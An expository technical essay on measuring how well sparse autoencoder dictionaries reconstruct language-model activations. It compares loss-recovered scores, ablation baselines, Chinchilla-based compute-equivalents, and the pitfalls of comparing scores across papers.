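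Nobody can measure the floor directly because no model reaches it. Researchers estimate it by fitting the curve to the losses of models they have trained, but different combinations of E and b can fit those losses almost equally well. Nanda's worry about precision is therefore serious for this method.

Measuring the loss of even one smaller model would show which of the two floors is closer to the truth. If b is 0.15, a model with a tenth of the compute should have a loss of 3.21 nats with the higher floor and 3.41 with the lower one. The measurement would also fall within the range of losses that the conversion uses.

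### What 90 percent of the compute would require

The formula can also be used to check ryan_greenblatt's guess of "well above 99%". A dictionary that preserved 90 percent of the compute could add at most R × (0.9^(−b) − 1) to the loss, which is 0.008 nats in the running example with the floor at 2.5 nats. That limit corresponds to a score of 99.9 percent with zero ablation as the baseline and 99.7 percent with optimal ablation, so it was a good guess. The invented dictionary adds 25 times as much loss as the limit.

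He also mentioned work on curve detectors, neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved edges. That work had explained about half of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10 percent of the bits. In the running example, recovering half of the loss relative to optimal ablation would add 1.5 nats to the loss, which the formula converts to about 0.01 percent of the compute. A loss score of 50 percent clearly doesn't mean half of the compute, although an image network would have different constants and the scaling law may not hold so far from the original model.

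### Where does an exponent of 0.15 come from?

The exponent agrees closely with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they estimated the loss as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A fixed budget allows many combinations of N and D, because compute is about 6ND. A larger model has to train on fewer tokens, which shrinks the parameter term and raises the token term. The loss is lowest when

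0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28

At this optimum the two terms stay in a constant ratio, so both must fall with compute at the same rate. Combining that condition with C = 6ND gives an exponent of

b = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

If we use this value instead of 0.15, the spliced loss in the running example corresponds to 11 percent of the original training compute with a floor of 2.5 nats, and 31 percent with a floor of 2.0 nats.

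Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats applies to other models much less well than its exponent does. The floor is specific to DeepMind's training text and tokenizer, and a model that splits text into longer tokens will have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. An evaluator who used 1.69 for the invented model would report 39 percent but could not tell whether the text justified that figure.

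Under the same law, the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.45. A compute-equivalent of 10 percent therefore corresponds to a model with about 35 percent of the parameters, trained on about 28 percent of the tokens, if its training divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way.

The Pythia models were not trained with the optimal split of compute between parameters and tokens. A 1.3-billion-parameter model needs far fewer than 300 billion tokens to use its compute well. By the Chinchilla formula, a somewhat larger model trained on fewer tokens would reach the same loss with about 15 percent less compute. That would lower the compute-equivalent of the Pythia-6.9B dictionary from 19 to about 16 percent. Both numbers are valid, but an evaluator should state whether the hypothetical smaller model belongs to the existing family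 or uses its compute optimally.

### Why the same increase costs a stronger model more

The reducible loss R, the denominator of Δ/R, shrinks as models improve. With b at 0.15, halving it takes about 100 times as much compute. Suppose there are two other models in the same family as the invented model, one trained with a hundredth of its compute and one with 100 times as much. Suppose also that all three have a loss floor of 2.5 nats and that splicing in a dictionary adds 0.2 nats to each model's loss.

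| Training compute | Clean loss (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Compute-equivalent after adding 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 3.5 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Same as the invented model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 100 times | 2.75 | 0.25 | 2% |

Perplexity rises by 22 percent in every row, but the strongest model needed much more compute than the weakest to achieve its last 0.2 nats of improvement.

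Delisle and Tan's Pythia results follow the same pattern. A curve of the form floor + aN^(−c) through their clean losses for Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B has a floor of about 2.77 nats and an exponent c of about 0.48. Three points fix the three constants exactly, so the fit proves nothing by itself, but the curve predicts a loss of 4.53 nats for Pythia-70M and they measured 4.54. (The exponent is much higher than 0.15 because only the number of parameters varies. The floor here also includes whatever loss remains because training stopped at 300 billion tokens.)

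| Model | Delta loss of its dictionary (nats) | Parameter-equivalent | Parameter-equivalent if every dictionary added 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 82% | 80% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 77% | 72% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 62% | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 19% | 23% |

The dictionary for Pythia-1.4B added the least loss of the four, but the resulting loss corresponds to a smaller percentage of its model's training compute than for the two smaller models. The percentages for the smaller models are rough, and the one for Pythia-70M is extrapolated below the smallest model in the table. The 19 percent for Pythia-6.9B depends less on the curve, because its spliced loss is close to Pythia-1.4B's measured loss.

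Stronger models are probably also harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32 active features on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The larger models needed more features in total to reach the same squared error. A dictionary of fixed size would therefore tend to leave a larger error in a stronger model, and each nat that the error added to the loss would correspond to more training compute.

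### GPT-2 small and the gap between two Pythia models

People also make this kind of comparison informally. A researcher released a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small and described their reconstruction scores as pretty good. The model's loss was about 3.3 nats, and it stayed below 3.6 with any one of the dictionaries spliced in. A commenter replied that 0.3 nats seemed substantial, since it was roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B on the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Pythia-2.8B has about seven times as many parameters as Pythia-410M.

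The commenter gave the figure from memory, but it is plausible. The curve through Delisle and Tan's results puts Pythia-410M at 3.52 nats and Pythia-2.8B at 3.07, a gap of 0.45, though they tested neither model. Those losses are for Wikipedia text with short contexts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured only 1.97 nats for Pythia-2.8B under their conditions, so the gap could easily be nearer 0.3 on other text.

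Another participant thought the comparison was probably about right but hard to make precise, because the GPT-2 dictionaries were evaluated on a different dataset and GPT-2 and Pythia use different tokenizers. A comparison within the GPT-2 family would avoid both problems, but GPT-2 small is already the smallest member. The participant suggested splicing dictionaries into GPT-2 medium and large instead, and comparing the spliced models with smaller GPT-2 models.

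The comparison also takes 0.3 nats from the wrong part of the curve. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and at that size, loss still falls quickly as models grow. In Delisle and Tan's table, Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M differ by 0.59 nats. Adding 0.3 nats to Pythia-160M's loss would take it about halfway to Pythia-70M's, to the level of a model with about 100 million parameters, or 62 percent of its size. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, its worst dictionary raises its loss to that of a model roughly a third smaller, rather than six-sevenths smaller, which is the gap between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-410M.

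The researcher who released the dictionaries welcomed the reference point and suggested changing the claim to say that the scores were pretty good compared with the team's previous results.

### GPT-4 at 10 percent

The best-known compute-equivalent is the one that Gao and colleagues reported in June 2024. They trained a dictionary with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. With zero ablation as the baseline, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. The same spliced loss corresponded to 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

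OpenAI's public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists this result among the work's limitations. It describes the spliced model as equivalent to one trained with "roughly 10x less compute" and adds that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

The two scores are compatible. Recovering 98.2 percent of the loss means the delta loss was 1.8 percent of the ablation gap. If zeroing the stream raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, the dictionary added 0.18 nats. With b at 0.15, a compute-equivalent of 10 percent means the delta loss was 41 percent of the reducible loss, so the reducible loss would be about 0.44 nats. If the gap was 20 nats, the dictionary added 0.36 nats and the reducible loss was about 0.87. Both cases are believable, so the number of nats the dictionary added cannot be determined from the published percentages.

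The passage that reports the 10 percent doesn't give the clean or spliced loss, name the evaluation text, or explain whether the researchers interpolated between smaller models or inverted a scaling law. They could probably have interpolated, since they had access to smaller models with the same architecture and training setup, and the scale on one of their graphs goes down to about a millionth of GPT-4's compute. Readers can't repeat the conversion using the paper's published scaling laws, because those describe the squared error of dictionaries, not the loss of language models.

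Some details of the setup probably affected the number:

- The researchers lacked the compute to train this dictionary until it stopped improving, so a fully trained one of the same size would probably have matched a somewhat larger share of GPT-4's compute.
- They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The gaps between GPT-4 and smaller models could be different on longer text.
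- In GPT-2 small, they found that splicing did more damage in later layers. If GPT-4 is similar, a dictionary halfway through the model might have scored better than one five-sixths of the way through.

The peer-reviewed version that Gao and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 repeats the 98.2 and 10 percent figures in the same section and still omits the losses and the method of conversion. The result may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it, whereas anyone with the Pythia models can recompute the 19 percent figure for Pythia-6.9B.

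Other researchers have since used the figure to explain why dictionaries need to improve. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites it to illustrate how much worse a model predicts when reconstructions replace its activations, then proposes adapting the model to the dictionary.

Charbel-Raphaël later made a similar but looser claim in a review of his own post. He wrote that dictionaries can reconstruct only "a much smaller model" because they reconstruct only 65 percent of the variance. The 10 percent compute figure for GPT-4 supports his conclusion, but explained variance is weak evidence for it, because one dictionary can leave far more variance unexplained than another and still add less loss.

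## Does the compute-equivalent measure what a dictionary has captured?

In late 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, argued that the usual ways of reporting a dictionary's effect on loss make severe damage look mild. He wrote that a language model with a state-of-the-art dictionary spliced into its residual stream usually predicts text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He got these figures by extrapolating along the Chinchilla scaling law. He guessed that most dictionaries preserve 1 to 10 percent of a model's performance on this scale, or even less. He would have been quite surprised if one preserved half, except in a model too small and weak to have much performance to lose.

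Bushnaq's main complaint was that linear scales hide how much more equivalent compute a stronger model loses for the same increase in loss. If we assume an exponent of 0.15 and a loss floor of 1 nat, a model whose loss rises from 4.5 to 5.0 nats matches one trained with 41 percent of the compute, while a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 leaves only 1 percent. A dictionary could miss half of a strong model's features, or even nine tenths, and still add only a fraction of a nat. Bushnaq thought the fraction of loss recovered was even more misleading than raw losses, because readers also need the clean loss and the ablation baseline to interpret it.

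He found most papers' scores hard to convert, so his range is only a guess. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published losses for Gemma-7B's residual stream that allow a rough check. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 and two assumed floors, since Gemma's true floor on this text is unknown.

| Dictionary | Delta loss (nats) | Score with zero ablation | Compute-equivalent, floor 1.69 | Compute-equivalent, floor 2.0 |
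|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, standard | 0.90 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Layer 20, standard | 0.49 | 97.2% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Layer 20, gated | 0.25 | 98.5% | 19% | 8% |
| Layer 13, gated | 0.21 | 99.25% | 24% | 12% |
| Layer 13, best gated | 0.07 | 99.75% | 60% | 45% |

Bushnaq's range fits the weaker dictionaries here, but the best one is far above it, as is Delisle and Tan's later dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, at roughly 62 percent. The table better supports his complaint about scale, because the zero-ablation scores all lie within three percentage points of each other while the compute-equivalents differ by a factor of more than 60.

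All of these figures are for one dictionary at a time, but Bushnaq pointed out that tracing how features in different layers affect one another requires splicing in several. If two dictionaries each add 0.2 nats to the invented model's loss, and the increases add up, the compute-equivalent falls from 11 to 2 percent. This is only an illustration, because the increases might instead overlap or compound.

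### How precisely does the evaluator need to know the scaling curve?

Arthur Conmy's objection that the measure is expensive has a fairly good answer. Training one model with a tenth of the original compute and another with a hundredth takes 11 percent of that compute in total, and the evaluator can reuse both models for every dictionary at every site. That is a modest expense for the company that trained the large model, but probably too much for most outside researchers, who need a public model family such as Pythia.

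Neel Nanda's objection that scaling laws are hard to determine precisely is more serious if the evaluator relies on assumed constants. With a floor of 2.5 nats and an exponent of 0.15, the invented dictionary has a compute-equivalent of 11 percent. Moving the floor by 0.1 nats either way changes this to 7 or 15 percent, and moving the exponent by 0.02 changes it to 8 or 14 percent. If both errors move the result in the same direction, it can be anywhere from 4 to 18 percent.

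Measuring even one smaller model removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has a loss of 3.498 nats. The evaluator may still not know the floor, but any assumed floor now has to come with an exponent that makes the curve pass through both measured losses:

| Assumed floor (nats) | Compute-equivalent with the exponent fixed at 0.15 | Exponent that fits the smaller model | Compute-equivalent with that exponent |
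|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1% | 0.27 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 0.15 | 11% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 0.088 | 13% |
| 1.69 | 39% | 0.070 | 13% |

With the exponent fixed, the estimates range from 1 to 39 percent. With fitted exponents, they range from 8 to 13 percent, because an error in the floor and the matching error in the exponent mostly cancel between the two measured points. These errors no longer cancel if the spliced loss is higher than the smaller model's, because the evaluator then has to extrapolate. Nanda's objection therefore applies strongly to converting a published delta loss with borrowed constants, as in the Gemma table above, but only weakly to comparing the spliced model with smaller models from the same family.

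### Does a compute-equivalent transfer between sites?

Conmy also objected that the measure doesn't work well for comparing dictionaries at different sites, because a splice affects the loss least at attention outputs and most in the residual stream. A poor dictionary for an attention output can therefore have a much higher compute-equivalent than an excellent one for the residual stream.

Leo Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model contain information of different importance. Conmy then corrected his comment, saying he now thought his point about sites was wrong because one could always rescale the compute figure into a "compute efficiency recovered". He still saw the measure as an addition to loss recovered, not a replacement.

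He gave no formula, but the obvious one copies the fraction of loss recovered. If K is the compute-equivalent with the dictionary and K₀ is the compute-equivalent when an ablation replaces the activations, the rescaled score is

(K − K₀) / (1 − K₀)

Suppose deleting one attention output in the invented model adds 0.03 nats to the loss, and a dictionary for it adds 0.006. With the floor at 2.5 nats, K is 92 percent and K₀ is 68 percent, so the score is about 76 percent. This better describes a dictionary that leaves a fifth of the damage.

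Rescaling requires an ablation baseline, which the compute-equivalent was supposed to make unnecessary. In the residual stream, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because every ablation reduces the compute-equivalent to almost zero. The invented dictionary's rescaled score is 11 percent under both zero ablation and optimal ablation, although its fraction of loss recovered is 98 percent under the first and 93.3 percent under the second. At the attention output, the choice matters as much as it does for the fraction of loss recovered.

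### Can two models with the same loss contain different things?

It is tempting to read a compute-equivalent of 10 percent as "the dictionary has captured 10 percent of the model". But the measure only establishes that the spliced model and a smaller model have the same average loss, and they could reach that average in different ways. Here is an invented case in which both the smaller model and the splice raise the loss by 0.2 nats:

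| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Loss added by switching to the smaller model | Loss added by the splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday phrases | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rare facts | 10% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All text | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The spliced model has the same compute-equivalent as the smaller model. It can still do arithmetic that the smaller model never learned, but it can no longer recall facts that the smaller model can.

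*Dmitry's Koan*, an online essay about how precise an interpretation of a neural network has to be, suggests a third kind of model with the same loss, called a natural degradation. An algorithm starts from the large model's trained weights and alternates gradient steps with random noise until it reaches nearby weights with a chosen, higher loss. The noise is meant to erase memorised details first and leave general abilities intact. In a hypothetical example, a model degraded to an older model's loss keeps its score on mathematics olympiad problems. For a future model, the essay counts an interpretation that matches such a degradation as a bigger success than one that matches an older, weaker model with the same loss. Natural degradation is only a proposal, but it shows why a smaller model isn't the only reasonable reference.

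Researchers could find out which abilities survive a splice by giving the spliced model and the smaller model the same tests. In the discussion of Bushnaq's argument, one participant suggested comparing scores on each subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a dictionary in place. Bushnaq agreed that such work was much rarer than it should be, and thought that anyone who trains a dictionary should spend some time talking to the degraded model to see how it is worse.

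Some of the added loss may also come from disturbing the later layers rather than from missing information. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, wesg (2024) found that reconstructions in GPT-2 small did about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as random errors of the same size. That fits this explanation, although Lee and Heimersheim later partly explained the result away. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. The remainder seems to contain fewer features that the dictionary has yet to learn, but it causes its full share of the loss increase, so the added loss doesn't simply reflect how many features are missing.

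The clearest evidence that the compute-equivalent doesn't measure only what a dictionary has captured comes from changing the language model and leaving the dictionary alone. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) freezes a trained dictionary and adds small corrections to the model's layers. The paper trains these corrections to bring the spliced model's predictions close to the original's, according to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics research. Predictions improve, so the compute-equivalent rises, although the dictionary is unchanged. The corrections may supply some of the missing computation themselves, but part of the original loss increase probably arose because the later layers couldn't handle unfamiliar inputs.

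"10 percent captured" would be literally true only if the added loss came entirely from information the dictionary left out, the dictionary left out the same things that a smaller model fails to learn, and training compute were proportional to the amount of content in a model. The last condition is doubtful even for ordinary models. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model with 10 percent of the compute has about 35 percent of the parameters, and the loss doesn't determine which percentage better describes its knowledge. Although the compute-equivalent is a good way to express how much predictive performance a splice destroys, it is a poor estimate of how much of the model's content survives.

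### How high does a score have to be?

In December 2023, the participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued about how much of a model's performance people would need to explain. One participant, ryan_greenblatt, gave an unchecked estimate that GPT-4 falls to GPT-3.5's level when less than about 98 percent of its performance is explained, with token or pair frequencies as the baseline. Using what he called napkin math, he put the right threshold for large models at about 99 percent. Buck, another participant, thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

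To see what these percentages mean, suppose the invented model's frequency baseline has a loss of 6.0 nats, the same as optimal ablation. The floor is again 2.5 nats and the exponent is again 0.15.

| Score | Loss increase (nats) | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03 | 68% |
| 98% | 0.06 | 47% |
| 93.3% (the invented dictionary) | 0.2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 4% |

On these assumptions, an explanation that scored 98 percent would lose about half of the compute. ryan_greenblatt was concerned about what the remaining few percent contains. Researchers who explain 90 percent of the performance may have explained only the abilities that weaker models already had, which did not pose a safety concern.

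Nanda called the 98 percent estimate a compelling point but doubted that interpretability needs anything like 99 percent. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, so he thought reaching 99 percent would be extraordinary. To support the argument that GPT-4's advantage lies in a few crucial places, he mentioned earlier research in which larger models had more tokens with almost no loss, rather than slightly lower losses everywhere. The models in that research were much smaller than GPT-3.5. He thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in a model would require something like 99.9 percent.

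In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported that existing methods couldn't reach 99 percent without including a large fraction of the model, even on pieces of behaviour. He suspected that this was because models are messy, but he wasn't convinced that useful applications need 99 percent. John Wentworth thought the methods were just primitive.

Another way to avoid the threshold is to test explanations on tasks where the stronger model is far ahead. ryan_greenblatt gave the example of programming problems where GPT-4 solves 50 percent and GPT-3.5 solves 20 percent. Whatever its score on web text, an explanation that preserved a 40 percent success rate would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected this to be about as hard as exceeding 98 percent on web text, because solving the problems uses so many parts of the model.

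This debate was about explanations that people can understand, which is a higher standard than reconstruction. Someone who wants a dictionary only to detect one kind of behaviour may not care that it damages predictions elsewhere. By 2025, Nanda had changed his mind about how interpretability would be useful, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed him. He no longer hoped to fully reverse-engineer models and saw the field as one safety tool among several. On that view, a low compute-equivalent is a real defect, but the dictionary can still be useful.

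### Perfect reconstructions that reveal nothing

A high score on any of these measures is also not enough by itself. Bushnaq noted that the network's standard basis, which treats each number in the activation vector as a feature, gives perfect reconstruction.

For GPT-2 small, whose residual-stream activations have 768 numbers, such a dictionary needs 1,536 features, two for each number. One is active when the number is positive and the other when it is negative. If the number is −3, the second feature has an activation of 3, and the decoder multiplies it by −1. The reconstruction is exact, so the delta loss and KL divergence are zero and the compute-equivalent is 100 percent. The fraction of loss recovered is also 100 percent under any baseline with a positive gap. But up to 768 features are active at once, and they are as hard to interpret as the original activations.

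Requiring few active features rules out this dictionary, but not one that has a separate feature for every direction an activation vector could point in and activates only the best match. That dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly with a single active feature, but it is just an infinite list of activation directions.

No real dictionary can be infinite, and a finite one could not feasibly approximate this one if activations were spread evenly over all directions. In 768 dimensions, a dictionary with one active feature would then need more than 10^767 features to keep the squared error below 1 percent. Real activations are far from evenly spread, however, and an evaluation set is finite. A dictionary with one feature for each token in the set would score perfectly on it. Checking scores on new text, the number of active features and the size of the dictionary together makes such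 a lookup table easier to spot.

A milder version of the problem could occur in dictionaries of realistic size. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals using fifty continuous variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A large dictionary trained on its activations might learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and an even larger one might add "fat giraffe". These features could reconstruct the activations well with only a few active at a time. But the part of the network that draws never uses the concept of a giraffe, so the features would misdescribe how it works. Given suitable values of the fifty variables, the network could draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

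The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. A dictionary of limited size has to cover all these tasks, so it may not have room for a thousand separate animals and may learn the fifty shared variables instead. The size limit discourages the overly specific features that the penalty on active features encourages.

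Sam Marks, another researcher in the discussion, worried more generally that dictionaries might pick up structure in the text rather than anything the model had learned. He and his collaborators trained dictionaries on the MLP activations of Pythia-70M, then on those of the same model with its weights replaced by random ones. The features from the random model looked much worse. Most had no obvious pattern and were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and the most interesting ones responded only to a particular token, such as "man".

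## When can scores from two papers be compared?

Two evaluations from 2026 spliced dictionaries into the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Both used text from the Pile and allowed 64 active features per token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports a score of 94.7 percent for its standard dictionary. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log posted in February, reports 83.6 percent for a dictionary with four times as many features. Most of the gap between the scores comes from the formulas used to calculate them. Splicing in the first dictionary raised the loss by 0.49 nats and splicing in the second raised it by about 0.56, a difference well within the log's margin of error.

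### The formulas in use

If C is the clean loss and L the spliced loss, the log's score is

2 − L/C

A dictionary scores 100 percent if it leaves the loss unchanged and 0 percent if it doubles the loss. For example, a dictionary with 8 active features at layer 12 of Pythia-410M scored 23.5 percent, so it raised the loss by 76.5 percent. The score is 1 − (L − C)/C, where C is the original model's loss and L is the loss with the dictionary spliced in. This makes it a fraction of loss recovered whose ablation baseline always has a loss of 2C. Calculating that baseline doesn't require ablating anything, but it also doesn't correspond to any real replacement of the activations.

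The denominator is the clean loss, so the score depends on how predictable the text is. A dictionary that adds 0.2 nats scores 93.3 percent if the clean loss is 3.0 nats and 90 percent if it is 2.0. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* acknowledges this problem for comparisons between models. It also warns readers to convert scores before comparing its results with those of Bricken and colleagues or those from SAELens, an open-source library for training and testing dictionaries. According to the log, SAELens measures its cross-entropy score against zero ablation.

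Here is the invented dictionary under each formula:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 1 − 0.2/(13.0 − 3.0) | 98% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 1 − 0.2/(7.0 − 3.0) | 95% |
| Loss recovered, optimal ablation | 1 − 0.2/(6.0 − 3.0) | 93.3% |
| Ratio formula | 2 − 3.2/3.0 | 93.3% |
| Delta loss | 3.2 − 3.0 | 0.2 nats |
| Compute-equivalent (floor 2.5, exponent 0.15) | (1 + 0.2/0.5)^(−1/0.15) | 11% |

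The two results are both 93.3 percent only because the invented optimal-ablation loss of 6.0 nats happens to be exactly twice the clean loss. Delta loss also depends on the base of the logarithm. Some papers use base 2 and measure loss in bits, so a delta loss of 0.2 nats becomes 0.29 bits, but the percentages are the same in either unit.

A KL score applies the zero-ablation formula to the KL divergence. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, so the score is 1 − K/K₀, where K is the divergence after splicing and K₀ is the divergence after ablation. This score isn't in the table because K and K₀ can't be calculated from the cross-entropy losses.

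The choice of formula can change which of two dictionaries looks better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma-7B. With zero ablation as the baseline, one for the residual stream scored 99.3 percent and one for the MLP output scored 93.3 percent. The ratio formula reverses the order, giving 95.3 percent for the first and 99.6 percent for the second, because it divides by the same clean loss at every site.

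### Text, context length and masking

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports a clean loss of 3.44 nats for Pythia-70M on the Pile, but Delisle and Tan measured 4.54 on Wikipedia. Under the ratio formula, a dictionary that added 0.2 nats to the loss on both texts would score 94.2 percent on the Pile and 95.6 percent on Wikipedia. The added loss would probably differ too, since a dictionary tends to reconstruct activations less well on text unlike its training text.

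Papers also use very different context lengths. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, the Expander paper used 128, and the February log used 256, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 1,024 for Gemma-7B and 2,048 for Pythia-2.8B. A longer context usually lowers the clean loss, because the model has more text to predict from, but it can also exceed the length a dictionary was trained on. In a discussion of one set of GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on 128-token passages, a tester found that they performed markedly worse beyond that length. Two evaluations of these dictionaries had disagreed, probably because one used very long prompts and the other stopped at 128 tokens.

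Software differences can also make scores disagree. In the same discussion, a researcher at first got very bad results with someone else's dictionary, because the researcher's code subtracted the decoder's constant vector from each activation before encoding it and the other person's code did not. The results were reasonable once the researcher corrected for this.

The way features are chosen affects the score even when the decoder stays fixed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* replaced one dictionary's trained encoder with a slower search that picks features one at a time and refits their strengths after each choice. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the dictionary's score from 82.8 to 90.1 percent and cut the added loss from 2.4 to 1.4 nats.

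Padding can improve a score without improving any prediction. Suppose half the positions in the running example are padding. The original and spliced models both predict these positions perfectly, but the zero-ablated model still has a loss of 13 nats there. Averaging over every position halves the clean loss to 1.5 nats and the spliced loss to 1.6, while the zero-ablation loss stays at 13. The delta loss drops from 0.2 to 0.1 nats, and the score rises from 98 to 99.1 percent. The ratio formula still gives 93.3 percent because it uses only the clean and spliced losses, which have both halved.

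Evaluators need to decide separately whether to splice at the first token, because it often has extreme activations. Leaving it unspliced removes what may be the dictionary's hardest reconstruction. If the ablated run also leaves that position unchanged, later layers still receive an activation they may depend on, so the ablation gap changes too.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes most of its protocol in an appendix. It runs the model three times on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile that were not used to train the dictionaries: unmodified, with the reconstruction in place, and with the residual stream set to zero. It averages the loss over non-padding positions. The released configuration file, not the paper, specifies whether the replacement also covers padding positions.

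### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

Evaluators process text in batches, and there are two ways to combine them. One is to compute a score for each batch and average the scores. The other is to average the losses first and compute a single score at the end. Suppose two batches contain the same number of tokens:

| | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablation loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
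| Batch 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 99.3% |
| Batch 2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 95.0% |
| Average of both | 3.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 98.0% |

The average of the two batch scores is 97.1 percent, but the average losses, which are those of the running example, give 98.0 percent.

To see why, let Δᵢ be the delta loss and Gᵢ the ablation gap in batch i. Dividing the averages gives

1 − ΣΔᵢ / ΣGᵢ = 1 − Σ wᵢ (Δᵢ/Gᵢ), where wᵢ = Gᵢ / ΣGⱼ

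so each batch counts in proportion to its gap. Averaging the ratios gives every batch the same weight. The two methods agree if all the gaps are equal, or more generally if the share of loss left unrecovered is unrelated to the size of the gap.

At sites with small gaps, averaging the batch scores can give a very different result from computing one score from the average losses. Suppose a dictionary for an MLP output adds 0.01 nats of loss in each of two batches, and the gap is 0.05 nats in one and 0.002 in the other. The batch scores are 80 and −400 percent, which average to −160 percent. Computing the score from the average losses gives 62 percent. This second method is better because the result doesn't depend on how the evaluator split the text, and a single batch with a tiny or negative gap can't dominate it.

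*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* defines its ratio score for each batch separately. The two batches in the table score 95 and 92.5 percent, which average to 93.75 instead of 93.3. The difference is small because clean losses usually vary much less between batches than small ablation gaps do.

The same issue has already caused a mistaken comparison for another measure, explained variance. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, was testing whether clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of several thousand fixed points, explains as much variance as a dictionary. He divided the total squared error by the total variance, the usual definition. He later found that SAELens and SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, averaged the ratios computed for each sample.

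Heimersheim's first comparison mixed the two definitions. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90 percent of the variance, and only dictionaries with more than 100 active features matched it. After he used one definition throughout and made a smaller correction to how he computed the variance, clustering explained 72 to 87 percent, which was comparable to standard dictionaries but worse than the better ones. He also found that the two definitions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. Either definition would therefore work for comparing dictionaries at one layer, as long as everyone used the same one.

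### Converting a percentage into nats

If S is the fraction of loss recovered, C the clean loss and A the ablated loss, then

Δ = (1 − S) × (A − C)

For a score R from the ratio formula, Δ = (1 − R) × C. Readers can use Δ to calculate the score under any other ablation whose loss they know. They can also calculate the compute-equivalent if they know how loss falls with compute for that family of models.

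The opening comparison used the second conversion. A ratio score of 83.6 percent means that the loss rose by 16.4 percent. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* doesn't list clean losses, but 16.4 percent of the 3.44 nats measured in the Expander paper is 0.56 nats. With that paper's ablation gap of 9.29 nats, the dictionary would score about 94 percent. This result is approximate because the borrowed losses come from an evaluation with shorter passages. The uncertainty in the 83.6 percent score is larger, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75.8 to 88.2 percent, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.83 to 0.41 nats.

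*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gives clean and zero-ablation losses for its Pythia and Qwen models, so its scores convert directly. These are for its standard dictionaries, all in the residual stream with 64 active features:

| Model and layer | Clean loss | Zero-ablation loss | Published score | Delta loss (nats) | Ratio formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 3.44 | 8.93 | 93.8% | 0.34 | 90% |
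| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.44 | 12.73 | 94.7% | 0.49 | 86% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 5 | 3.44 | 8.75 | −55.0% | 8.23 | −139% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 2.96 | 10.96 | 94.9% | 0.41 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 2.96 | 11.96 | 94.6% | 0.49 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2.29 | 15.98 | 98.3% | 0.23 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2.29 | 23.30 | 93.6% | 1.34 | 41% |

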